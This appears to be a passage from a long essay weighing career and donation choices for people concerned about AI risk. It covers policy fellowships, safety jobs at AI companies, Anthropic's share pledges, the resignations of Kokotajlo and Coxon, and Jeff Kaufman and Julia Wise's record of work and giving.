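Neyman assumed that *s* was a little above 10 percent. At that value, the cost is near or above the top of his range for a one-year fellowship and well above it for a two-year one. The last row shows the most favourable case, in which none of the 90 percent of alumni who stay in policy would have worked there otherwise. That is hard to believe, because they had all applied for a policy fellowship. But the money also pays for a year or two of the fellow's work, so counting all of it as the cost of her later career overstates that cost.

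The Career Accelerator may be cheaper. Horizon wants it to serve 100 to 150 people a year and distribute more than $1 million in grants, or roughly $7,000 to $10,000 per participant. If 5 percent of participants changed career because of it, each additional career would cost about $130,000 to $200,000 in grants, plus staff costs. The programme began in April 2025, so it is too early to know how many participants will stay in policy.

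Other evidence suggests that training does change careers. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya, who works at Coefficient Giving, describes the funder's 2023 survey of 329 people in or near work on global catastrophic risks. When asked for the four main influences on their careers, 60% named, without prompting, a programme or organisation that the funder's capacity-building team supported. But most respondents had already entered the field or seemed likely to, so the survey left out people who attended the same programmes and then did something else. Respondents who named a programme as a major influence might also have reached the same job without it.

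Asya's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. At Neyman's price, that money would have to create 150 to 300 additional careers a year. The survey cannot show whether it did, and many of the programmes train technical researchers instead of policy staff.

Cost-effectiveness also varies widely between programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* modelled how much extra quality-adjusted research different programmes produce. The estimates ranged from 4.7 research years per $1 million for the Atlas Fellowship to 340 for undergraduate stipends, a seventyfold difference. If policy programmes differ even a tenth as much, the choice of programme matters a lot to donors.

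### Whether policy needs people more than research does

Supporters of advocacy argue that technical safety work does little good if AI companies can ignore it. A law can make companies adopt a safety measure even when it slows them down. One forum writer estimated that fewer than 60 people in the United States work full-time as advocates on AI governance, and wanted as many academic researchers as possible to join them. Another counted 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made from its AI fund in 2025, only three of them for policy work.

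A reader replied that the count had missed several large policy grants, including those to GovAI, the Oxford AI Governance Initiative and the Center for a New American Security. The writer conceded that searching for the word "policy" was a weak method, but said these groups were all charities, which can do only limited lobbying. The corrected figures therefore support the narrower claim that Coefficient Giving funds plenty of policy research and very little lobbying.

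*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that 40 current members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI, compared with a handful in early 2023. Advocates can take this as a sign that persuasion works, but legislators might have started talking about AI without any lobbying, because AI systems also became far more capable and familiar over those years.

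More money for AI policy work may arrive soon. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when the companies go public and to spend some of their money on policy. He doubts that the field, in its present state, can absorb that much funding. If he is right, donations to advocacy will become less valuable and people who already know Washington will become more valuable, which is a reason for the researcher to move early.

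That does not mean she should become a lobbyist. The group that advertised for a policy adviser wanted someone credible with Republicans and conservatives, and was not looking for technical AI safety experience. A former Senate aide might do that job better. The researcher's knowledge is more useful in work such as testing models or explaining to officials what a test can detect. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* notes that being able to explain technical ideas clearly often matters more in such jobs than being at the forefront of research.

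In 2024, *Akash's Shortform* urged governance staff and many technical researchers at AI companies to spend at least two hours seriously considering whether to leave. Akash thought that competition between the companies limited what insiders could change, while governments were still unsure what to do. The guide to career costs is more cautious, arguing that most technical people should probably never join the government, because someone will still have to do the science even if the government needs many more experts.

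Policy work can also do harm. An effective altruist who helps write a bad rule may not find out for years, and 80,000 Hours warns that the risk of accidental damage is higher in government than in most other AI governance work. Some advocates regret relying on President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, because only one party supported it.

### Effective altruism on a CV

Journalists were reporting on policy staff's links with effective altruism two years before the guide suggested that these links might hurt applicants more than party affiliation would. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon, which was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would turn lawmakers' attention from harm AI was already doing to speculative catastrophes.

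Horizon kept growing despite the publicity. Its cohorts have more than doubled in size since its launch, and it lists the White House and the Departments of War and Commerce among its past hosts. But those placements go back to 2022, so they do not show how many fellows the Trump administration has accepted. A congressional office or think tank can also take a fellow whom the White House would refuse.

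Officials who screen candidates themselves can easily discover a link to effective altruism. Fortune's *Trump tests job candidates asking who won 2020 election* (2025) reports that a background check for jobs in the Trump administration covered candidates' online presence and donations. A researcher who has posted on the EA Forum under her own name should assume that officials will see those posts.

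In the two known cases, the administration hired Dean Ball but dropped Collin Burns before he could start at CAISI. The objection to Burns may have been about Anthropic rather than effective altruism, so the cases are better evidence that a conservative record like Ball's helps than that a link to the movement rules someone out.

A strict ban would exclude a large part of the field. In Coefficient Giving's survey, 25 percent of respondents named a university group among their main influences, 20 percent named 80,000 Hours and 12 percent named effective altruism conferences. An administration that rejected all of these people could still hire computer scientists from elsewhere and former officials like Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, but it would have more trouble finding someone who had spent years studying how AI systems might escape human control.

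### Serving an administration one opposes

The blogger Ozy Brennan considers Trump a threat to American democracy and recommends donating to Democrats. Yet Brennan thinks anyone willing and able to serve in Trump's administration, as a political appointee or civil servant, should probably do so, except in jobs that would help the administration overthrow democracy. In Brennan's view, Trump's first term resembled an ordinary Republican presidency because many advisers and civil servants thwarted his authoritarian instincts. Brennan believes some appointees are doing similar good now, for example by making AI regulation somewhat saner.

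The opposing case is that a capable official cannot choose which of the administration's aims she serves. If she makes an agency run better, she also makes it better at carrying out orders she disagrees with. Her reputation may reassure people who would otherwise object. A respected safety researcher at CAISI, for instance, could make the government's testing look rigorous even if the White House ignored every result.

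How much this matters depends on who would do the job without her. If it would otherwise go to a loyalist with no knowledge of AI, the agency might test models badly, and she could prevent that. If the post would otherwise stay empty, she adds both her restraint and her competence. Empty posts were common at first. Fortune reported in March 2025 that the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, still had many open positions.

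Restraining the administration from within may also be harder than it was in Trump's first term. The administration now asks job candidates questions meant to ensure their values align with Trump's agenda, so a researcher who opposes him might have to hide her views to be hired. Senior career staff whom Trump has moved into Schedule Policy/Career can lose their jobs for subverting his directives. Some civil servants who left the government had valued public service but doubted that speaking up would let them do their work as they saw fit, according to Cobb County Courier's *Civil servant exodus*.

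Trump's supporters object to the plan itself. The America First Policy Institute's *Tales From the Swamp* accuses career staff in his first term of delaying policies, withholding information and leaking to the press, and argues that unelected employees should not obstruct lawful policies that voters' representatives support. The think tank wants such staff to be easier to fire, but its argument applies under any president. A Democrat who wants officials to slow Trump's lawful policies would have to accept Republican officials doing the same under a Democratic president. The objection is much weaker against an official who argues openly for a safer policy, carries out the lawful decision and resigns if she cannot accept it.

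Brennan advises people who take these jobs to stay close to friends who will hold them to their principles, and to save enough money that they can afford to quit. The researcher whose pay falls by $117,000 would need to save most of that money before she changes jobs.

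## Jobs at AI companies: salary, equity and influence

A technical researcher who moves to Washington often takes a pay cut. If she instead joins a safety team at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, she may become rich while doing direct work. OpenAI gives its roughly 4,000 employees an average of $1.5 million each in stock, more than any earlier technology start-up, according to Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. A few very large grants can raise an average, so a typical employee may get much less.

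The software engineer in the hypothetical job offer had to choose between working and giving. A safety researcher at one of these companies can do both, and she may also influence how the company behaves. But she may do harm if she helps it build dangerous systems sooner. Leaving influence aside, the value of a year in the job is

(*g* + *p*)*V* + (1 + *m*)*D* − *H*

As before, *g* is the fraction by which she is better than the runner-up, *p* is the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty, and *V* is the value of the runner-up's year. *D* is how much more she gives away than the runner-up would have, *m* is the number of dollars the company adds to each dollar she gives, and *H* is the harm.

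Suppose *V* is $300,000 and she is 10 percent better than a runner-up who would certainly take the job. She gives away $200,000 in shares, and the company matches them one for one. Her research adds $30,000 and her matched donations add $400,000, so more than 90 percent of the benefit comes from the donations. If the runner-up would have given just as much, *D* is zero and she adds only $30,000, half of what the software engineer donates each year. MacAskill could assume that whoever took Sophie's lucrative job would give little away, but that assumption is much riskier at Anthropic, where many employees have pledged shares to charity.

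### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* recommends some jobs at the leading companies because a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens there. 80,000 Hours first published the review in 2023 and revised it in May 2024, after a year of events that made the organisation more worried about such jobs. 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) summed up the new position as "it's complicated", since the answer depends on the role and the company. The review's list of leading companies dates from summer 2024, before most of the rise in Anthropic's share price.

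Another version of the review, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, describes these jobs as among the best ways to gain AI-specific career capital. It also warns that some roles could do substantial harm and that the jobs can be extremely hard to get. Fortune (2026) reports that some applicants to Anthropic spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. An employer in such demand can probably fill most posts, so *p* is likely to be close to zero, and a new employee has to be clearly better than the runner-up to add much through her work.

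80,000 Hours also asked 11 experts whether people who want to reduce the risk should take jobs that make AI systems more capable. It published their anonymous answers in full in *Anonymous advice*, warning that some might contradict its own views. One expert wished the companies would slow down somewhat, but did not think it obvious that capabilities work does more harm than good. The same expert would probably have answered differently if confident that faster progress was extremely bad.

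One writer on the EA Forum always says no to software engineers who ask whether to work at a leading AI company. By contrast, 80,000 Hours told a critic in the comments on *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that a job at one of these companies can be the best next step for some people, even in roles outside safety.

### Whether safety staff speed up AI

The most common objection is that employees help to build the systems they fear. Koehler (2023) accepts much of this and argues that the vast majority of roles at these companies, including many outside research and engineering, probably speed up AI progress. Critics extend the objection to safety teams. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, and a researcher who describes a dangerous capability may inspire someone else to build it.

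Anthropic's plans make this worry more pressing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi reviewed the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In his reading, the business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that effort fails. A safety researcher who makes Claude, the company's AI model, trustworthy enough to do research unsupervised would also advance that plan, even if she didn't want to.

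Employees sometimes defend their jobs by saying that the company would otherwise hire someone else. In 2015, 80,000 Hours stopped using this argument to defend harmful jobs. The argument also makes the employees' safety work look less valuable, since someone else would do that too.

They have a better reply, based on the relative size of the two fields. If 3,000 people work on alignment and 300,000 on making AI more powerful, one more safety researcher enlarges the first group by 1/3,000. Even if all her work also made AI more powerful, she would enlarge the second by only 1/300,000, so her proportional effect on safety would be a hundred times greater. The true ratio is probably smaller, because a researcher inside a leading company affects the pace of progress more than the average person in the larger group. But the harm would outweigh the good only if the ratio were far smaller, or if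 speeding up AI progress by a given percentage did far more damage than the same percentage increase in safety work could repair.

Someone who trains or sells more powerful models cannot use this reply. She has to justify the job by her donations, her influence or a later move into safety work. 80,000 Hours' current rule against doing harm for a greater good also applies to her much more directly.

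### Independence and a stake in the company

Employees also give up some independence. One forum critic warned that managers can order them to do research they never agreed to do, and that employing them may make the company look more careful than it is. In favor of these jobs, *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* argues that talented colleagues and good mentors improve a researcher's own work, and that few places outside the companies have so many people thinking hard about AI.

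Some insiders criticise their employers in public. When Jacob Coxon announced his resignation in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Employees can also change decisions by acting together, as OpenAI employees did when Greg Brockman withdrew his $25 million from Leading the Future.

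Employees have little formal power at Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, while a special class of employee shares can vote only on certain questions. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company chooses most of the directors. In Zvi's reading, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. An employee who wants the company to slow down must therefore rely mostly on persuading her colleagues or the founders.

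Her shares may make her less willing to try. Suppose she held $1 million of Anthropic stock at February 2026 prices. Her stake would have been worth about $3.2 million when the company went public. A law that cut the company's value by a tenth would then cost her $320,000, which might bias her against it.

A promise to give the money away only partly solves this problem. She no longer gains personally from the shares she has pledged, but she still wants their price to rise for the sake of the charities she supports. If the company adds three shares for each one she gives, a fall of $1 in the value of her own gift costs those charities $4. An effective altruist could therefore persuade herself to oppose a good law for unselfish reasons. Selling or donating the shares as soon as the rules allow would help more. She could also remind herself that she will lose much more than her savings if AI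 kills everyone.

Like anyone who earns to give, employees may also gradually adopt their rich colleagues' values, which at an AI company include views on risk. Fortune reported that Anthropic itself worries that money will come before the mission. One forum member expected most newly rich employees to become more selfish and find excuses to keep what they had meant to give. He noted that surprisingly few people under 40 have given away millions after a windfall.

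MacAskill's remedy for this was a binding commitment. Anthropic offered its early employees something close to one, letting them pledge up to half of their shares to nonprofits when they joined. Another forum member thought, but was not certain, that the pledges were legally binding because the shares had already gone into donor-advised funds. Such a pledge protects the donation if the employee later becomes greedy, but it doesn't keep her from becoming less worried about the technology.

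### How much Anthropic's staff have promised

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate by Forbes of about $3.7 billion for each of them, which would put the pledges at

7 × $3.7 billion × 0.8 ≈ $21 billion

That estimate dates from when investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, or $14.10 a share. Investors in the public offering later paid $83 a share. At that price, the same pledges would be worth about $120 billion if the founders had kept all their shares, but at least two of them have sold some. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged a sale at $25.91 a share, and the sellers included Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. They may have kept the money or given it away.

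Anthropic matches employees' own pledges to donate shares. It gives one share for each share donated by people who received their job offers on or after May 17, 2024, and three for each share donated by staff with earlier offers. Under the older terms, an employee with $1 million in stock could pledge half and keep $500,000, and charities would eventually receive $2 million. The software engineer, giving $60,000 a year, would need 33 years to donate that much.

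| Source of money | Amount | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | About $21 billion at January's estimate, possibly over $100 billion now | The founders have promised 80% of their wealth |
| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion | Partly depends on employees keeping their promises |
| Company match for those pledges | About $53 billion | Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares |
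| Company match for gifts in August 2026 | $2 billion | Anthropic handed over about 28 million shares in October |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | The company controls the fund and has committed $200 million |

UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, gives the figures for employees' pledges, the match and the fund, based on a share price of about $95. The headline total is the sum of those three. It cannot include the founders' pledges in full, because at that price the founders' pledges would be worth far more than all the employees' pledges combined.

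The match is about 2.3 times as large as the employees' own pledges. If the only rates are three to one and one to one, roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. The August gifts are better evidence of generosity than the pledges, because employees have already given the shares away. They gave between $670 million and $2 billion of their own stock that month, depending on how much of it qualified for the higher rate.

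More than half of the $156 billion is in the Public Benefit Fund, which may do little for AI safety. The fund's first commitment will pay for research on how AI affects workers, and the fund may also directly pay communities that lose jobs to automation. It may not spend anything on political contributions or lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

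Employees will choose where their own gifts go, and many have ties to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement, but that Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, two of the movement's best-known organisations. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* predicts that the movement will also receive part of the money from OpenAI shares. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* reports that charities are already approaching AI employees about causes as unusual as wild animal welfare.

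### What this money means for other donors

An engineer outside the AI companies may reasonably ask whether anyone will still need her $60,000. The answer depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. One common assumption is that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good, so that a dollar does half as much good when the field has twice as much money. If AI safety now gets *F* dollars a year and the new donors add *A*, then

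value of her dollar later ÷ value of her dollar now = *F* ÷ (*F* + *A*)

Suppose that *F* is $1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving planned to spend in 2026, and that employees' pledges and the match, $76 billion in all, reach charities evenly over ten years. The research post in the first hypothetical becomes better than donating when *g* + *p* exceeds the value in the last column. That threshold was 0.2 before the new money.

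| Share of the new money that goes to AI safety | Extra AI safety money per year | Value of her $60,000 in today's terms | New threshold for taking the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $380 million | $43,000 | 0.14 |
| 10% | $760 million | $34,000 | 0.11 |
| 25% | $1.9 billion | $21,000 | 0.07 |
| 50% | $3.8 billion | $12,500 | 0.04 |

If a quarter of the money goes to AI safety, she should take the job even if she is only 10 percent better than a runner-up who would certainly accept it. At the old threshold, she should have declined. The founders' wealth would lower the threshold further, as would the shortage of good projects that Leicht fears.

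The money might also arrive late or not at all. Much of it depends on the share price of one company in a volatile industry, and effective altruists planned around a similar fortune before FTX collapsed. Some of it will go into donor-advised funds, where it can stay for years before reaching a charity. An engineer who donates this year helps before most of the new money has been spent, so the expected windfall is a reason to give sooner as well as to change jobs.

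It is also a reason to fund what the new donors cannot or should not fund. Donor-advised funds cannot support political candidates, and charitable money from Anthropic doesn't raise the limit on what one person may give to a campaign (though its employees can give their own cash, as some did to Bores). A group that tests Anthropic's models or campaigns against the company may be able to get money from Anthropic's shareholders, but people will trust its criticism more if it doesn't need to. A few hundred software engineers could pay for several such groups.

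### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Two researchers who left AI companies over safety put their shares at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that banned them for life from criticising it, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper wrote, in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, that anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. She thought a typical stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

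Kokotajlo refused. He found his equity hard to value but thought it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He confirmed that he meant $85 of equity for every $15 of other wealth, so he was risking almost six times as much as his family would have left.

Vox published the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never used the clause and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). He promised not to take vested equity from people who declined to sign, and said that OpenAI was already changing its exit documents. Under that promise, Kokotajlo could keep the shares he had been ready to lose. But OpenAI could still control when former employees sold their shares, which limited the value of keeping them. Another former employee who would not sign had been warned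 that he might be excluded from future share sales.

The change in terms is the clearest result of Kokotajlo's decision, and it also helped other former employees. He shares the credit with the people who gave Vox the documents and with colleagues whose departures that month drew attention to the company. He also kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI, though he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. That August he said publicly that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

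Forum members debated whether Kokotajlo would have done more good by signing and donating the money. One argued that signing would have made him much less useful in future, because nobody who has promised not to criticise a leading AI company should hold a senior position in AI safety, especially in policy. Another replied that ordinary confidentiality agreements are common and harmless, but agreed that a secret promise not to criticise is far worse. The case for signing would have been stronger for an engineer who planned to leave the field and had nothing to say about the company.

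### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on September 8, 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and had moved to safety research a week before he quit. In posts announcing his departure, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives".

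Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest and that he left after four, so he received none. Unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked shares he had already earned, Coxon gave up only shares that had not vested. He could have criticised the company just as freely two months later and kept his first shares. He also still owns shares in OpenAI.

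He has not said what the Anthropic shares would have been worth, so any figure is a guess. If his grant had been close to OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year, the first six months' shares would have been worth about $750,000. If he had waited until November to speak, instead of speaking in September, and had donated all the shares and received the one-to-one match, charities would have got $1.5 million.

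Coxon gained some credibility in return. He pointed out that he no longer had any reason to talk up Anthropic's value, which answered people who dismiss such warnings as marketing. His OpenAI shares weaken the point only slightly, since he criticised OpenAI just as harshly. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure to race would do later.

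More than 125 million people or accounts viewed his post, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, although a view may last only a second. More unusually, people still working at the companies publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent unless governments regulate it better or the companies slow down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70 percent.

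In his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, Coxon urged researchers at the companies to stop telling themselves that the technology will arrive whatever they do, and to demand different conditions. He thought recent accidents had made an agreement among American companies more achievable, and that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* said in the first days that it was too early to know whether he would change anything. By late October, Anthropic had agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but in Zvi's reading of the prospectus, it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Nobody has shown that Coxon's resignation led Anthropic to accept the evaluators, whereas OpenAI changed its exit terms within weeks of Kokotajlo's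 resignation.

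## Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise's choices about work and giving

Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a married couple in Boston, have made decisions about work and money almost every year since 2008, all smaller than Daniel Kokotajlo's single decision to risk most of his family's wealth. They publish what they earn and give. Wise trained as a social worker and now works to support the effective altruism community. Kaufman, an engineer who became a biosecurity researcher, gave to both Carrick Flynn and Alex Bores. Between them they have tried earning to give, direct work, voluntary pay cuts and political donations.

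### Half of a growing income

In their first full-time jobs, Wise earned about $21,000 a year and Kaufman, a programmer, about $65,000. Wise recalls in *Donations and budgeting 15 years in* that they decided to give away all of her salary and half of his, but forgot they would have to pay tax. They gave 32 percent. Kaufman joined Google in 2012 so that he could donate more, and since 2014 the couple have aimed to give half of their joint income. The table uses figures from *Donations*, a page on Kaufman's website.

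| Year | Kaufman's work | Joint income | Donated | Share | Left before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Programming | $86,000 | $27,809 | 32% | $58,191 |
| 2016 | Google | $327,000 | $160,635 | 49% | $166,365 |
| 2021 | Google | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% | $382,000 |
| 2023 | Pandemic detection | $153,800 | $74,000 | 48% | $79,800 |
| 2025 | Pandemic detection | $176,400 | $142,484 | 81% | $33,916 |

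Kaufman and Wise gave about half of their income in 2016, 2021 and 2023, but in 2021 they gave more than five times as much as in 2023 and kept almost five times as much. Donating a steady percentage can therefore do much more good in some years than in others.

Kaufman first left Google in January 2017 to help Wave build a mobile payment system in a low-income country, for about half the pay. In *Leaving Google, Joining Wave*, Kaufman (2017) planned to cut his giving from 50 to 30 percent, or from roughly $150,000 a year to $50,000, because his work would now do most of the good. He estimated that three years at Wave would be worth more than twice his donations from Google, even with a 50 percent chance that the project failed. By September he was back at Google, and the couple still gave 49 percent that year. He already suspected that earning to give was not the best use of his time, but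 he couldn't find another job that suited him.

### Moving to pandemic work

In June 2022 he left again, for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which sequences the genetic material in wastewater to look for new pandemics. His direct work is on pandemics, but he thinks AI makes it more urgent by giving people advice that once required an expert virologist.

In *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory*, Kaufman (2022) explained that effective altruists now had much more money, so his donations mattered less. He had also long been sceptical of work on existential risk because the people doing it could rarely tell whether they were making progress. He thought pandemic projects had become an exception, and he had found one in Boston that could use his skills.

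Less than twelve weeks passed between the first conversation and Kaufman's first day in his new job. One of the friends who prompted the move worked at 80,000 Hours and suggested biology. Kaufman had three strong options when he gave notice at Google, and he chose one eleven days later. Google had already taken him back once, which probably made leaving less risky for him than it would be for most engineers.

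FTX collapsed five months after Kaufman started. If he had waited until the end of the year, the abundance of money would have been a much weaker reason to go, but his other reasons would have been just as good.

In his last four full calendar years at Google, the couple gave an average of $277,000 a year. In 2023 and 2024 they gave an average of $77,000. The move therefore cost about

$277,000 − $77,000 = $200,000 a year

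in donations, or about $160,000 if the exceptional year 2021 is left out. In the terms of the engineer's hypothetical job offer, the move was worth making if (*g* + *p*)*V* exceeded that sum. If a year of the runner-up's work was worth $300,000, *g* + *p* had to be above two thirds, so Kaufman had to be far better than the runner-up or the post had to be likely to stay empty. If it was worth $1 million, 0.2 was enough. Kaufman has said that many projects mainly lack committed people to start them, which is a reason to think *p* was high.

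Kaufman doesn't claim to know precisely how valuable his work is. In an exchange on the EA Forum, he said he would have to estimate how likely someone is to engineer a dangerous pathogen, how much sooner his team would detect it, how much harm the warning would prevent, and how much of that was due to him. He also asked whether other people neglect the problem because they think his organisation is handling it. If they do, some of his work replaces work that others would have done.

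### How much to give up

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He compared refusing to give with letting a child drown in a shallow pond to keep one's clothes clean. On a strict reading of his argument, people ought to keep giving until another gift would hurt them as much as it would help anyone else. Singer's writing helped inspire the philosopher Toby Ord to start Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members usually pledge 10 percent of their income, far less than they would have to give on the strict reading.

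Kaufman and Wise kept $382,000 before tax in 2021, so by Singer's strict standard they gave too little. Wise called what they had left an absurd amount of money. When they started out, she wanted to give away as much as possible, while Kaufman wanted to keep a share of any raise so that he would have a reason to seek one. They compromised on 50 percent, and he preferred not to go higher.

Kaufman's reason is practical, and Singer could accept it. Suppose someone who earns $100,000 could double her salary with some effort. If she keeps half her salary and seeks the raise, she gives $100,000. If she has promised to give away everything above $40,000 and sees no point in seeking the raise, she gives $60,000.

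Wise argues for limits largely on the basis of what the couple could live with. For years each of them had a weekly allowance, at first $27 and later $55, for clothes, books and other optional spending. The allowance gave Kaufman some money that Wise would not worry about, but she enjoyed the spending more than he did. They tracked every dollar for 13 years, then stopped because it had become a hassle. They also paid for a nanny, mostly for convenience, when group childcare would have been cheaper. In a 2019 essay, Wise defended such choices more generally. She argued that people have several goals, and that someone who wants to do good effectively need not judge a treat or a present for a friend by how much it helps the world.

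A donor who ignores such limits may burn out and stop. On a constant salary, giving 50 percent for four years adds up to the same as giving 10 percent for twenty. Kaufman and Wise have kept giving about half for more than a decade, so their limit seems to have suited them. But they are unusual, and couples who tried the same and gave up are less likely to write about it.

Limits are harder to set for careers than for donations. A donor can pick a percentage and keep the rest, but a job takes up most of her working hours, and there may always be a more useful one. When Kaufman left Google, he had mixed feelings about how the movement had become more demanding through its emphasis on careers, though he thought this emphasis had pushed him in a good direction.

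### Whether a pay cut counts as giving

Giving What We Can says in *How does working at a nonprofit or charity change my pledge?* that such work doesn't change the pledge, and that staff who left better-paid jobs still give the share they pledged. Someone who leaves a job at $200,000 for one at $100,000 might reasonably feel that she has already given half her income, but the organisation doesn't count the pay cut towards her pledge. It adds that a member may resign from the pledge if it is stopping her from doing more useful work.

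A reader challenged this rule in *Ask Giving What We Can anything, all week* (2024), a question session on the EA Forum. The reader thought that someone who turns down a job at twice her salary in order to do good is already donating close to half of what she could earn. Luke Moore replied for the organisation that salary a member gives up counts towards the pledge only if she could actually receive it. If her employer offers $100,000 and she asks for $90,000, she has given $10,000, but refusing a $200,000 offer that another employer once made her doesn't count.

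The rule makes the pledge easy to check, since nobody can verify what a person might have earned elsewhere. But it doesn't measure sacrifice. Kokotajlo could have lost a fortune without fulfilling any part of a pledge, while a banker who earns $1 million fulfils hers by giving $100,000.

*Beyond the dichotomy*, another forum post, reports that everyone on Giving What We Can's staff regards useful work and donations as compatible, and that several of them take a voluntary pay cut as well as giving 10 percent. It also describes the opposing view, held by other people, that direct work does so much more good that a donation hardly matters. Suppose a researcher earning $100,000 does as much good each year as a $300,000 donation. Giving $10,000 would add about 3 percent to that. She would lose the gain if the tighter budget made her work 4 percent less well, for example because she took on freelance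 jobs or moved further from the office. The gift probably wouldn't affect the work of someone with comfortable savings, but a junior employee in an expensive city may do more good by keeping the money.

Kaufman's move from Google cut the couple's income by hundreds of thousands of dollars. Under Moore's distinction, none of that counts, but the 10 percent of his salary that he then gave up at SecureBio, the nonprofit he now works for, does. When Wise's employer stopped allowing voluntary pay cuts, he raised his own pay cut to 75 percent. He ended the arrangement in early 2026 because money left with an employer can help only that employer, and he wanted to choose where it went.

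The pledge itself is less definite about politics. Giving What We Can's *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?* says that members commit their money to the organisations they believe can best use it to improve other people's lives, and that these need not be registered charities. A member could therefore argue that a campaign qualifies if she honestly believes electing the candidate is the best use of the money.

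Kaufman and Wise are stricter with themselves. They pledged 30 percent of their income, and their published total for 2025 includes neither the $29,200 they gave to candidates nor the $61,000 of salary that Kaufman gave up. With both included, and his lost salary added to their income, they gave

($142,484 + $29,200 + $61,000) ÷ ($176,400 + $61,000) = 98%

before any refund from Bores's campaign. By their usual method, though, a year in which they gave only to candidates would appear in the table as zero.

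### Spending the savings

The couple could give so much in 2025 because they took $72,000, about half of the published total, out of their savings. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, Kaufman (2026) explains that he expects powerful AI very soon and wants to influence how it turns out. He also expects people who got rich from AI to start giving more, so money spent now can help build organisations that will use those donations well.

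Kaufman thinks long-term savings will improve his family's life only if the world stays fairly normal, which he considers increasingly unlikely. If AI goes very badly, he expects savings to be mostly useless, and if it goes very well, he expects everyone to be rich. He puts the chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028 at about 55 percent, including 10 percent for a disaster that kills him and his readers, but asks people not to put much weight on the numbers.

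On those figures the normal world still has a 45 percent chance of lasting until 2028, so the argument also depends on how much he would suffer in it. He would not suffer much, because the couple would have about $1 million left after paying off the house, and they collect $4,800 a month in rent. Their net worth even rose by 18 percent that year because their retirement funds did well. A researcher who went straight into a nonprofit has no such wealth to fall back on, and one of Kaufman's readers, with far smaller retirement savings, wrote that the post had made them slightly anxious. Kaufman's years at Google paid for the 2025 donations as well as the earlier ones, which is a point in favour of earning first and moving to direct work later.

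### The case for giving to candidates

On June 6, 2026, 17 days before Bores lost, Kaufman wrote that political donations should become his main form of giving. Charities hold most of the money people have set aside to do good, including much of what Anthropic's employees are about to give away, and they can't give any of it to candidates. Richer donors face the same cap on campaign gifts as he does. Kaufman concluded that ordinary cash from people like him is unusually well suited to filling this funding gap, which he considers among the most important.

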